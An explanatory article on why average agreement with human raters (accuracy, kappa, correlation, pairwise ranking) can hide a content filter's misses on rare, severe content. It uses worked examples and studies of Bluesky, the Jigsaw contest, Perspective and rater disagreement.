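# Why average agreement with raters can mislead about a content filter's safety value

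## What does a content filter do, and what counts as a miss?

A content filter is a program that scores each message, image or post for how likely it is to break a set of rules, and flags whatever scores above a chosen threshold. Social media platforms use filters to find threats, hate speech and pornography among far more posts than their staff could read. Chatbot companies run them on what users type and on what the models write back. Developers usually test a filter by measuring how well its output matches the labels on a test set, averaged over the whole set. The labels come from people called raters, or sometimes from another model. Because the worst content is very rare, a filter can match the raters almost everywhere and still let most of that content through.

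### From score to action

A content filter gives each message a score, usually between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the score estimates the probability that the message breaks the rules. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for developers, uses spam as its example. With the threshold at 0.5, an email that scores 0.99 and one that scores 0.51 both go to the spam folder. If the threshold rises to 0.95, only the first of the same two emails does.

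Filters in real use have more parts than this but work on the same principle. Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, publishes its moderation labels, and Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) used them to audit the system from outside in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*. When a user posts an image, Bluesky sends it to a commercial classifier, which returns scores for about a hundred visual categories. Fixed rules then turn some of those scores into labels. Under the version of the rules that Bluesky has made public, a post gets a "self-harm" label if its self-harm score is 0.96 but not if it is 0.95. Depending on the label and the reader's settings, the app then hides the post, covers it with a warning or shows it with a badge. Labeling is fast, with a median delay of 5.5 seconds for the "porn" label.

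On many services, a flag sends the content to a human moderator instead. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes the usual process. A user uploads something, and the service checks it against databases of known violating material and publishes it. Later, a classifier flags it or another user reports it, a moderator reviews it and perhaps removes it, and the uploader may appeal. Moderators can't review everything at once, so services rank the queue. Meta ranks its queue by how much harm the content could do, how quickly it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

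If the score falls below the threshold, the filter takes no action. Ofcom notes that human moderators commonly see only what a classifier has flagged or a user has reported. A post that the filter doesn't flag therefore stays up until somebody complains, which can take days. On Bluesky, where staff apply the "threat" label by hand, Singh and colleagues found that the median threat label arrived 10.8 days after the post.

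The same kind of filter can monitor chatbot conversations in real time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that, when they flag something, can trigger added instructions to steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a two-stage system for subjects such as biology and self-harm, in which small, fast classifiers pick out relevant content and a slower reasoning model evaluates it. Some newer filters, such as the one in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), accept rules written in plain language. That filter still produces a safety score, and someone still has to choose the threshold for flagging content.

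Companies also run filters over logged conversations. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations or accounts, and trained staff then read the flagged material in context. They may dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. One case became public after the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that its automated system had detected the perpetrator's ChatGPT account, that human reviewers had examined it, and that the company had banned it in June 2025 without finding the "credible and imminent planning" that would have led to a police referral. The filter did not miss this account, because a miss here means a failure to flag, regardless of what people do with the flag afterwards.

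### Misses, false alarms and the basic rates

To test a filter, we compare whether a rater says each item breaks the rules with whether the filter flagged it. There are four possible outcomes, and a confusion matrix is a table that counts the items in each. The Bluesky audit provides a real example. Singh and colleagues drew 1,000 posts at random from the 2025 stream. Two of the researchers labelled every post as safe or unsafe, and a third settled disagreements.

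| | Raters: breaks the rules | Raters: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 (correct catches) | 0 (false alarms) |
| Not flagged | 21 (misses) | 973 (correctly left alone) |

A miss, or false negative, is violating content that the filter does not flag. A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless content that it does flag. Four rates follow from the table:

- Recall is the share of violating items that the filter flags, here 6 out of 27, or 22%. One minus recall is the miss rate, here 78%.
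- Precision is the share of flagged items that really violate the rules, here 6 out of 6.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, here 0 out of 973.
- The base rate is the share of all items that violate the rules, here 27 out of 1,000, or 2.7%.

Precision and the FPR both concern false alarms, and people often confuse them, but they have different denominators (flagged items for precision, harmless items for the FPR). When nearly all items are harmless, a filter can flag only a tiny share of the harmless ones and still have a queue made up mostly of them. Its FPR is then low even though its precision is poor.

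Six catches are too few to support the perfect precision in this table. In a separate sample of 555 posts that Bluesky had automatically labeled, the raters agreed that 90.3% were unsafe, which is probably closer to the true precision.

How many of the 21 missed posts count against the filter depends on what one thinks it is for. Seventeen fell into categories that Bluesky's staff apply by hand, such as rude, intolerant and threatening posts. Only four were of a kind that the automatic system was supposed to catch. The filter therefore caught 6 of the 10 posts it was meant to catch, and 6 of the 27 that the rules forbid. An engineer who wants to improve the image classifier needs the first figure, and someone who wants to know what users run into needs the second. Both figures depend on the raters' labels being correct, although raters often disagree.

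The base rate describes the content, so it is the same for every filter. Recall, precision and the FPR depend on both the filter's scores and the threshold. If the operator raises the threshold, the filter flags less, so false alarms fall and misses rise. Lowering it has the opposite effect. A filter's operating point is the threshold at which it runs, together with the resulting recall and FPR. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a standard procedure in which the model estimates the probability of a violation and the developers then use held-out data to pick a threshold that meets a target for precision, recall or cost.

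Service providers, as Ofcom puts it, have to decide what rates of each error they will accept. No technical fact settles that choice. Platforms face the same tension when they change their wider enforcement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) disclosed that violent and graphic content took a larger share of views on Facebook because of changes the company had made to reduce mistakes. Meta then took further measures to bring that share back down.

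### Severity

A confusion matrix counts all misses equally. An unflagged insult and an unflagged, credible death threat each add one to the false-negative cell.

The missing quantity is severity, which *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) defines as the intensity of the harm that violating content does. Some filter developers build severity into their categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes OpenAI's moderation system, contrasts a call to kill everyone in some group with a claim that the group's members are dishonest. Both are hateful, but the system has a separate subcategory for the first. *BingoGuard* (2025), a filter for chatbot responses, has four severity levels for each topic. For invasion of privacy,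 the lowest level covers general discussion and the highest covers instructions that someone could act on.

Jiang and colleagues surveyed 1,696 people in eight countries about the severity of different kinds of online content. They asked how large a fine the poster of each kind deserved and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. Respondents could write any number. In every country, the answers rose exponentially from the mildest kind of content to the most severe. American respondents put child exploitation imagery at almost 15 times the severity of clickbait. When the same people rated how upsetting each kind was on a five-step scale, the ratio fell to 1.88, since nobody could go higher than "extremely". The answers about fines are opinions rather than measurements of harm, and rankings of many kinds of content differed quite a lot between countries. But countries agreed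 most about the two ends of the list, and the result suggests that a short rating scale can shrink the differences that matter most.

The most severe content is also usually the rarest. In a random sample of traffic to OpenAI's systems, Markov and colleagues found that 0.17% of items were hateful and 0.03% were hateful and also threatened or called for violence. On Bluesky in 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 219,712 "rude" labels and 11,640 "threat" labels, a ratio of about 19 to 1. Moderators applied these labels, so the counts leave out content that nobody reported.

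Part of the explanation is how people draw categories. "Hateful and calling for violence" is a subset of "hateful", so it can't be larger. A subset can still be a large share of its category, as in OpenAI's sample, where extremely graphic material made up about half of the violent content. More generally, violations of any kind are a small part of traffic. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put removals at less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. The true rate of violations is harder to know, because a count of removals leaves out the violations that Meta missed.

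### Which of two filters is safer?

Imagine a platform that handles 1,000,000 messages. Of these, 9,900 are mild violations, such as insults, and 100 are severe, such as credible threats of violence. The other 990,000 are harmless. The platform is choosing between two filters, each of which comes with its threshold already set, and a trial on all the messages gives these counts:

| | Messages | Filter A flags | Filter A misses | Filter B flags | Filter B misses |
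|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild violations | 9,900 | 9,400 | 500 | 8,400 | 1,500 |
| Severe violations | 100 | 40 | 60 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless messages | 990,000 | 5,000 | n/a | 5,000 | n/a |

Each filter flags 5,000 harmless messages, so false alarms don't show which one is safer. Filter A misses 560 violations in total and filter B misses 1,505, but A misses 60 of the 100 severe messages and B misses only 5. A platform that picks A removes 1,000 more insults and lets through 55 more credible threats. Someone who thinks insults do nearly as much damage as threats might prefer A, but few people buying a filter for safety would.

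The table makes the choice look easy because it separates mild violations from severe ones. Buyers rarely have such a table. More often they have one or a few test scores for each filter, computed from labels that record only whether a message breaks the rules. Which test score, if any, would have shown a buyer that A lets most of the threats through?

The largest platforms face this question in practice. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares new systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, requires each model to meet accuracy benchmarks, and deploys a system only when it has consistently beaten the existing methods. These checks are sensible, but whether they would lead a company to choose A or B depends on what the benchmarks measure.

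### Choosing a model and choosing a threshold

There is an obvious objection to the example. If Filter A misses too many threats, why not lower its threshold?

Lowering the threshold would sometimes work, depending on the scores A gave the 60 missed threats. If most of them scored just below the current threshold, a lower one will catch them but also cause more false alarms. If they scored near zero, the platform would have to flag almost everything to catch them, so it needs a different model.

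Both situations occur in practice. Singh and colleagues took 336 images that Bluesky had labelled automatically and searched for the closest unlabelled lookalike of each one. Among the lookalikes they found 36 rule-breaking posts that the automatic system had missed. In 22 of them, a relevant score had reached at least 0.55 but stayed below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught some of these, but the reduction might have had to be large. For self-harm, the median shortfall was 0.21, so catching half of those near misses would have meant lowering the threshold from 0.96 to about 0.75. In the other 14, no score that the rules used came close to the threshold. The classifier had given high scores in other categories, but Bluesky's rules ignored those categories, so catching these posts would have required a new rule.

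Setting up a content filter involves choosing a model, which determines how well the scores separate violating from harmless content, and a threshold, which sets how many misses the operator will accept to avoid a false alarm. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains the difference with a weather example. Estimating the chance of rain is a statistical problem, while whether to take an umbrella is a practical decision that two people with the same forecast can reasonably make differently.

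Different metrics suit the two decisions. Some summarise a model over every possible threshold, which is convenient for a buyer who hasn't picked one yet, but they include thresholds at which nobody would run the filter. Others measure a model at a single threshold, so a good model with a badly set threshold can score lower than a worse model with a well-set one. The usual advice, as in Google's *ROC and AUC*, is to compare models by the area under a curve that covers all thresholds, then use points on the curve to pick a threshold. For comparing models this way, Google says the test data should be roughly balanced between the two classes. The data in the two-filter example is far from balanced, with 99 harmless messages for every violation and 9,999 other messages for every severe one.

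## What does average agreement with raters measure?

The most direct way to test a filter is to count how often its answers match the raters' answers. Accuracy does this for yes-or-no labels, and similar measures exist for orderings and graded scores. All of these measures average over the whole test set. For example, a large public contest used one of them to judge how well models rank comments by severity.

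### The Jigsaw severity contest

Jigsaw, a unit of Google that works on online abuse, ran the contest on Kaggle, a site where teams compete to build the best-scoring model. It closed in February 2022. Entrants had to score the severity of each of about 14,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Jigsaw had previously asked raters to judge comments one at a time and settled disagreements by majority vote. But raters have different standards for what counts as toxic, and a majority vote discards how they split. This time the raters saw two comments and marked the more harmful one. A strict rater and a lenient rater may disagree about whether an insult is toxic and still agree that a threat is worse.

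*Build a Toxic Comment Classifier with RoBERTa and PyTorch Lightning* (Dutta, 2021) describes the scoring rule for the measure Kaggle called "Average Agreement with Annotators". For each of about 200,000 pair ratings, an entry earned 1 if its scores put the two comments in the same order as the rater had, and 0 otherwise. The final score was the average, so random guessing would get about 50%.

Under this rule, ranking a mild insult above a death threat lowers the score exactly as much as swapping two mild insults. Jigsaw chose this deliberately because it wanted a ranking from innocuous to outrageous in which "the middle matters as much as the extremes". That is reasonable for a general scale of nastiness, but a filter meant to catch the worst content needs accuracy at the extremes more than in the middle.

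Contestants could check their models on a separate set of rated pairs. *Toxic Comments Hunter* (Wang and Zhu, 2022) reports agreement of no more than about 67% on these pairs for any of its simple models, which relied on word frequencies. *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* (maze508, 2022), by a contestant who finished 40th among 2,302 teams, reports about 68% for a model of the same kind and 70% for the best of eight neural language models. The best neural model scored little more than two points above a much older method.

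A different set of pairs could reverse the models' order. While the contest was running, teams could also see their scores on about 5% of the final test data. maze508 found that the word-frequency models did well on that portion and the language models did badly.

According to maze508, most of the top 50 teams jumped more than 1,000 places when the full results came out. In *Jigsaw Rate Severity Of Toxic Comments*, Kim, Park and colleagues blame their disappointing result on relying on the visible score alone. An average agreement score therefore means little unless readers know which comments it covers.

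### The ceiling set by raters who disagree

No entry could have scored 100%, because the raters contradicted one another. Each applied their own notion of toxicity. Jigsaw observed that people often choose at random when both comments are harmless, but agree much more when one is obviously worse. Several raters often judged the same pair, and a model that gives each comment one score can put the pair in only one order. If three raters split two to one, the model can agree with at most two of them. If half of all pairs split this way and the raters agreed on the rest, the highest possible score would be 83%.

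The Allen Institute for AI's *What's the BEST performance on your data?* is a tool that calculates such a ceiling for ordinary labels. It computes the best score possible for an oracle that knows how people label each item on average. The contest has a further complication because preferences can be circular. If raters put comment X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, no set of scores can satisfy all three preferences.

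A model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, so the agreement rate between raters is not the ceiling it is often taken to be. Suppose the raters split two to one on every item. Two raters picked at random then agree 56% of the time, but a model that always sides with the majority agrees with a random rater 67% of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this with simulated raters whose labels were partly random. On a scale corrected for chance, the raters' agreement with each other was 0.16, while a simple model trained on both raters' labels reached about 0.35 with them because it was more consistent. In further simulations, this advantage could disappear when the raters used information that the model lacked. A filter that agrees with raters better than they agree with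 each other may therefore only be more consistent than they are.

### Perspective, and agreement with the wrong thing

Jigsaw's best-known product is Perspective, a free service that scores how toxic a text is from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how it became the field's standard tool after its launch in 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied it.

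In 83 of those papers, researchers mainly tested how well Perspective matched a set of labels. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a good match proved less than it seemed to. If the labels marked hate speech, the test measured how well Perspective tracked something it was not built to detect. If they marked toxicity, they usually came from the same labeling scheme as Perspective's training data, so a good match meant only that the model had learned the scheme. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one likely to make people leave a discussion. A calmly worded threat fits that definition poorly, so a filter could match labels based on it almost perfectly and still be of little use against such threats.

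Perspective gives separate scores for threats and for severe toxicity, but later work generally kept only the overall toxicity score. Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, and a higher overall score doesn't mean that the content is worse or that a larger share of raters would object to it.

Researchers also used Perspective in place of human raters. They labeled datasets with its scores, trained models on those labels, and then graded the models with Perspective again, so a model got credit for copying Perspective's mistakes. The standard also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which rescoring a well-known set of prompts with a later version cut the number labeled toxic by 49%. The same rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark.

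Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason, and says Jigsaw won't directly help users migrate. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets so that researchers can still compare new tools with it. They also point out that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so closed competitors may be no better.

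### Accuracy, correlation and kappa

Most filter tests use labels on single items rather than comparisons between pairs. Three kinds of agreement measure are common, and the two-filter example has all the numbers needed to calculate them.

Accuracy is the share of items on which the filter and the raters agree. Filter A correctly flags 9,440 messages and leaves 985,000 harmless ones alone, so its accuracy is 994,440 out of 1,000,000, or 99.44%. Filter B gets 993,495 right, or 99.35%. Both figures are less than half a percentage point above the accuracy of a filter that flags nothing, which is 99% because 99% of the messages are harmless.

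Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation divides the covariance of the two sets by the product of their standard deviations, and equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman correlation does the same calculation on ranks, so only the order counts. When both the raters and the filter give yes-or-no answers, the two versions are identical and follow from the four cells of the confusion matrix:

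correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

TP stands for correct catches, TN for items correctly left alone, FP for false alarms, and FN for misses. The result is 0.78 for Filter A and 0.73 for Filter B.

Cohen's kappa deals with the problem that a filter can agree with raters by luck. Richie and colleagues give the standard formula, which in words is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

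Chance agreement is how often a filter and the raters would agree if each flagged as many messages as it does now but picked them at random. The raters mark 1% of messages as violations and Filter A flags 1.444%. By chance, both would mark 0.01 × 0.01444 of the messages as violations and 0.99 × 0.98556 as harmless, which adds up to 0.97585. Filter A's kappa is therefore (0.99444 − 0.97585) / (1 − 0.97585), or 0.77. The same calculation gives 0.72 for Filter B.

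| | Filter A | Filter B | A filter that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.44% | 99.35% | 99.00% |
| Correlation of yes-no labels | 0.78 | 0.73 | undefined |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Severe messages missed, out of 100 | 60 | 5 | 100 |

Filter A wins on every measure of agreement. Kappa does at least expose the filter that flags nothing, which accuracy makes look respectable.

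Both filters would also compare well with human raters. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites an agreement of 0.5 between raters of Wikipedia discussion comments, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa. For *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), a collection of labeled song lyrics, four raters reached a kappa of 0.65 on whether a passage was toxic and 0.57 on how severe it was. The comparison is loose because the material is different. Still, a buyer who saw a kappa of 0.77 would have little reason to suspect that the filter misses most threats.

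Kappa can't show this because it uses only the totals in the confusion matrix. A third filter might catch all 100 threats and 9,340 of the insults, with the same 5,000 false alarms. It would have as many correct catches as Filter A, so its accuracy, correlation and kappa would be identical to A's, even though A misses 60 threats. A specialized filter that flags the 100 threats and nothing else would identify threats perfectly, but its kappa would be 0.02 against labels that mark every violation.

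### How little a rare group can move the average

The example reflects a general limit. Accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy within each group of items, where the weights are the groups' shares of the test set:

accuracy = (share of group 1 × accuracy on group 1) + (share of group 2 × accuracy on group 2) + …

Accuracy within a group is between 0 and 1, so a group that makes up a share *s* of the items can change overall accuracy by at most *s*. Severe messages are 100 out of 1,000,000, so missing all of them lowers overall accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

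The same sum explains why A beats B on accuracy. B gives 55 more correct answers than A on threats, which adds 0.0055 to its accuracy, but A gives 1,000 more than B on insults, which adds 0.1. To match A's accuracy, B would need to catch another 945 threats, and there are only 100 in total.

Kappa has no such simple bound, but the effect is about as small here. Filter A's kappa would be 0.773 if it caught every threat and 0.768 if it caught none.

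For pairwise agreement the limit is roughly twice as high, since each pair contains two items, either of which could be rare. Extremely toxic comments can be rare even in a dataset built to study toxicity. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), five people rated each comment, and the median rating was "Extremely toxic" for only 1% of comments, against 53% for "Not at all toxic". About 2% of random pairs from such a dataset would include an extremely toxic comment, so a model that got all of those pairs wrong would lose about two percentage points of agreement.

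A more realistic failure would lower average agreement much less. Suppose a model ranks every extremely toxic comment below 5% of the milder ones. It still gets about 95% of the pairs that match an extreme comment with a milder one right, so it loses only about a tenth of a point. But a filter that used this ranking to flag the top 2% of comments would miss every extreme one. The eight language models that maze508 tried in Jigsaw's contest differed by up to about 0.7 points on the practice pairs, so a loss this small could easily go unnoticed. The loss would be larger if Jigsaw included more extreme comments than a random draw would, which it may have done.

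Pearson correlation can avoid the limit if the raters give graded scores, because a very high rating has a large effect on the result. The size of that effect depends on the rating scale. Suppose that in the two-filter example harmless messages score 0 and insults score 1, and that the score for threats comes from the two American ratios in the survey by Jiang and colleagues. If threats score 1.88, as on the five-step scale, the correlation between flags and severity is 0.78 for Filter A and 0.73 for Filter B. If threats score 15, roughly the ratio when respondents could write any number, the correlations are 0.46 and 0.47, so B scores slightly higher. Spearman correlation puts A ahead again because it converts the ratings to ranks, which place a threat only about 1% farther from the harmless messages than an insult.

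### Where these measures work well

Pairwise agreement and correlation are convenient for comparing models because they don't require a threshold. Accuracy and kappa need one because they compare yes-or-no answers. The disadvantage of leaving out the threshold is that two models' scores can correlate above 0.8 and still lead to different decisions when the threshold is strict.

Pairwise comparisons also capture graded judgments. A yes-or-no label puts an insult and a death threat in the same class, whereas a rater who compares the two records which is worse. Jigsaw's design therefore collected information about severity that most test sets lack. The problem was its scoring rule, which gave every comparison the same weight.

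Ordering a review queue, such as Meta's, is probably the best use for this kind of score. If moderators eventually read everything, the filter's scores affect only how long each post waits, and pairwise agreement is a fair measure of how often the worse of two posts comes first. If they have time for only the top tenth, most of the pairs in the average consist of two posts that nobody will read.

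## How far can raters' labels be trusted on severe content?

Accuracy, kappa and pairwise agreement all count any disagreement with a rater as the filter's error. But the rater may have misjudged the item, or the two may be following different rules, in which case neither has made a mistake.

### When the filter and the raters follow different rules

Public test sets may define harm differently from the filter being tested. *Iris Content Guard*, by Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), presents a filter for logged chatbot conversations and tests it on ten public benchmark sets. They first had two large language models (LLMs) re-judge every item under the filter's own policy, then removed the items whose original label both models rejected. This removed 16.0% of the user requests and 16.2% of the chatbot responses. Nearly nine in ten of the removed items had been labeled harmful.

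The removals also changed the filters' ranking. Mistral's Shieldstral had the highest average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, on the original requests, but came sixth out of seven on the remaining ones. The two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, were themselves among the models compared, and the procedure deleted any item on which both of them contradicted the label. That would inflate their scores, although Qwen3.8-27B, which did no judging, gained about as much. Many of the deleted labels probably conflicted with the policy, but others may have marked harmful items that LLMs tend to miss, and the procedure provides no way to distinguish the two.

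A single label can also merge several rules. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, separated three of them: offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, and fixed formulas turned the scores into one label per rule. On OpenAI's public moderation dataset, the new labels matched the original ones 86% of the time for wording, 75% for intent and 70% for instructions.

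The merged label can hide large failures. On a set of real chatbot conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 99% of the items that the original labels marked unsafe. When Zhang and colleagues asked it to apply one rule at a time, it caught 16% of the items labeled for harmful intent and 29% of those labeled for usable instructions. Some of that gap may come from GPT-4.1, whose scores only approximate human judgment. Still, intent and usable instructions often distinguish a dangerous message from a rude one.

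### What a majority vote discards

Most test sets settle disagreements between raters by majority vote. This works well against careless mistakes. If three raters each err independently 10% of the time, their majority errs only 2.8% of the time. But a vote can't remove an error that most raters share, and it treats a real difference of opinion as a mistake.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) studied Instagram comments that five raters had graded for the severity of cyberbullying. All five raters chose the same grade for just 4.1% of the 9,553 bullying comments with a clear winning grade. A comment that three raters call moderate and two call severe enters the dataset as "moderate", just like one that all five call moderate.

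The voting rule also determines how much of a test set counts as violating. For *BiaSWE* (2025), a Swedish dataset on misogyny, two to four experts read each of 450 posts. At least one expert saw hate speech in 288 posts, and all the experts who read the post saw it in 172. A filter that flagged exactly those 288 posts would have no false alarms if one expert's vote were enough to label a post hate speech, and 116 if the vote had to be unanimous.

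Some researchers drop the disputed items, which can remove a large share of the harmful content a test is meant to measure. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harms in chatbot responses, had 525 items, and raters disagreed on 143 of them. A fifth rater then judged 57 of the disputed items harmful, which raised the overall harm rate from 17.5% to 23.6%. By those figures, 46% of the harmful items had been in dispute.

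Raters can agree on most items and still often disagree about the harmful ones, because nearly all of their agreement can come from harmless items. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of AI-generated hateful images, two raters agreed on 96.0% of images, but their chance-corrected agreement was 0.562. Together with a third rater's decisions, these numbers imply that about 5% of the images were hateful and that the first two raters disagreed on roughly half of those. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports an even wider gap for scams, with raw agreement above 97% and an average kappa of 0.25 (also corrected for chance).

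Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, tried to measure how much majority labels flatter a filter. They used 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, each with four to ten raters, and wanted to separate slips from settled opinions. Some raters had judged the same comment more than once. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability *p*, two of their answers will differ with probability *r*:

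r = 2p(1 − p)

On one group of fairly contested comments, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies a 17.6% chance (*p*) that any single label differs from the rater's settled opinion. Gordon and colleagues used such rates to remove the estimated slips, then scored filters against each rater's settled opinion instead of the majority label.

One model's ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a random violating comment above a random harmless one, fell from 0.973 to 0.726, and its recall fell from 0.83 to 0.50. The model's own errors explain little of the drop, because even a hypothetical filter that always gave the majority's answer had an ROC AUC of only 0.734 and a recall of 0.49. About half of all settled "toxic" opinions were therefore about comments that the majority had called harmless. The study treats toxicity as yes or no, so it doesn't show how many of those opinions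 were about threats and how many were about insults.

### Do raters agree more on severe content?

If raters agree best about the worst content, the labels in the tail may be more reliable than the rest. The cyberbullying data point that way:

| Winning grade | Comments | All five raters agree | At least four agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5,137 | 2.4% | 22% |
| Moderate | 3,929 | 4.9% | 28% |
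| Severe | 487 | 16.2% | 45% |

Raters were about seven times as likely to be unanimous on a severe comment as on a mild one, but at least one of the five still dissented on 84% of the severe comments. The difference in unanimity comes partly from the scale. A rater who disagrees with "mild" can choose "moderate" or "not cyberbullying", whereas one who disagrees with "severe" can only choose a lower rating.

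Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined a dataset in which three raters labeled each post hateful, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed most often on offensive posts (67.9%), followed by hateful posts (50.5%) and normal ones (35.5%). A standard model trained on the majority labels matched those labels on 80% of the undisputed posts and 58% of the disputed ones.

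Carelessness probably explains only some of these splits. The raters highlighted the words behind their choices, and when two of them split between "hateful" and "offensive", their highlights overlapped substantially 73% of the time. They seem to have noticed the same words but set different thresholds for calling them hateful. The four main raters for *DisaBench* likewise ranked categories of harm in almost the same order but differed on how severe the harms were.

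Experts don't always do better. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot responses to serious mental health situations. They agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, while chance alone could produce about 50% agreement.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) looked at where such disagreements fall. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and then rated 360 chatbot responses on five-point scales. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a measure where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Ratings varied most on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least on those about ADHD. They varied only slightly more when the user's condition was severe,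 with an average deviation of 0.55 points for high severity, 0.50 for moderate and 0.51 for low.

Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists held different standards. One gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 for "boundaries" because they lacked an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. An average of their scores reflects neither standard, and adding more raters would only change the mix of standards being averaged.

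Raters may agree more when the question is narrower and comes with a written rubric. For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists sorted 20 posts into four levels of suicide risk and never differed by more than one level. Twenty posts provide little evidence about the rarest levels, and a single psychiatrist supplied the other 496 labels in the dataset. But judging how much risk a post shows may well be easier than judging how well a chatbot replied to it. If so, labels for filters that screen users' messages would be more reliable than those for filters that screen the replies.

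### Severe content that ordinary raters miss

Studies that measure agreement by severity are biased toward obvious cases, because a comment counts as severe only if enough raters recognized it as severe. If all five raters fail to see that a comment is a threat, the dataset records it as harmless, with unanimous agreement.

Raters' labels are relatively reliable for blatant content. *AnimalFarm* found that raters rarely disagreed about images with explicit hateful props such as a noose. Labels are far less reliable for grooming, which, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out, often consists of praise, small talk and questions about a child's day. A rater who sees one message at a time has no reason to mark any of it, and may be applying the instructions correctly by leaving it unmarked.

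Other severe content takes specialist knowledge to recognize. For *Harmful Suicide Content Detection*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had medical experts label 452 Korean posts, because such posts use drug names, slang and abbreviations that laypeople may not know. The experts often needed the preceding posts to understand what a post meant.

Raters' age matters too. For *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025), 66 Chinese participants aged 13 to 21 spent 15 days collecting language that young people find toxic and adults don't. Adult raters would mark such language as harmless, although young people are its targets. The study covers toxicity in general, so it shows that adults miss some harmful language but not how much severe content they miss.

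A large comparison of trained and untrained raters found very little agreement between them. In *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) had 19,422 YouTube videos labeled by ten trained communication students, whom they call experts, and by groups of three paid online workers, who decided by majority vote. Measured against the students' labels, the workers' labels had a ROC AUC of 0.52, where random guessing would score 0.50. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.70.

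The result shows that human labels can differ greatly depending on who the raters are and how they were trained. It doesn't prove that untrained raters miss severe content, because the study's categories of harm include clickbait and online gaming, and a worker may reasonably think that a gaming video is harmless. Most videos also had only one student's label.

### Blind spots that a filter shares with its test

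Suppose 60 of the 100 threats in the two-filter example use coded language, and the raters mark them as harmless. Suppose also that Filter A misses these same 60, which is plausible if it learned from labels by similar raters. Only 40 messages in the test set are then labeled severe, and A flags all of them. Its measured recall on severe content is 100%, but its true recall is 40%.

Filter B flags at least 55 of the coded threats, but the test counts each one as a false alarm, so B's score drops for catching them. Calculating recall separately for severe messages or giving them extra weight would not reveal the problem, because those scores use the same labels. If a filter misses the same threats that the labels miss, no metric computed from those labels can show it.

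LLMs increasingly do the rating, which creates another way for filters and tests to share mistakes. A jury of LLMs labeled 60,361 training records for Iris Content Guard. Ovalle and colleagues found that the jury matched the majority of three human raters on 88% of 2,574 requests and 83% of 4,274 responses. These figures are also averages, so readers can infer little from them about the most severe items.

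In the filter's main test, a panel of three other LLMs labeled the responses. Using different models keeps the filter from scoring well by copying one jury's quirks, but it doesn't correct for mistakes that LLMs share.

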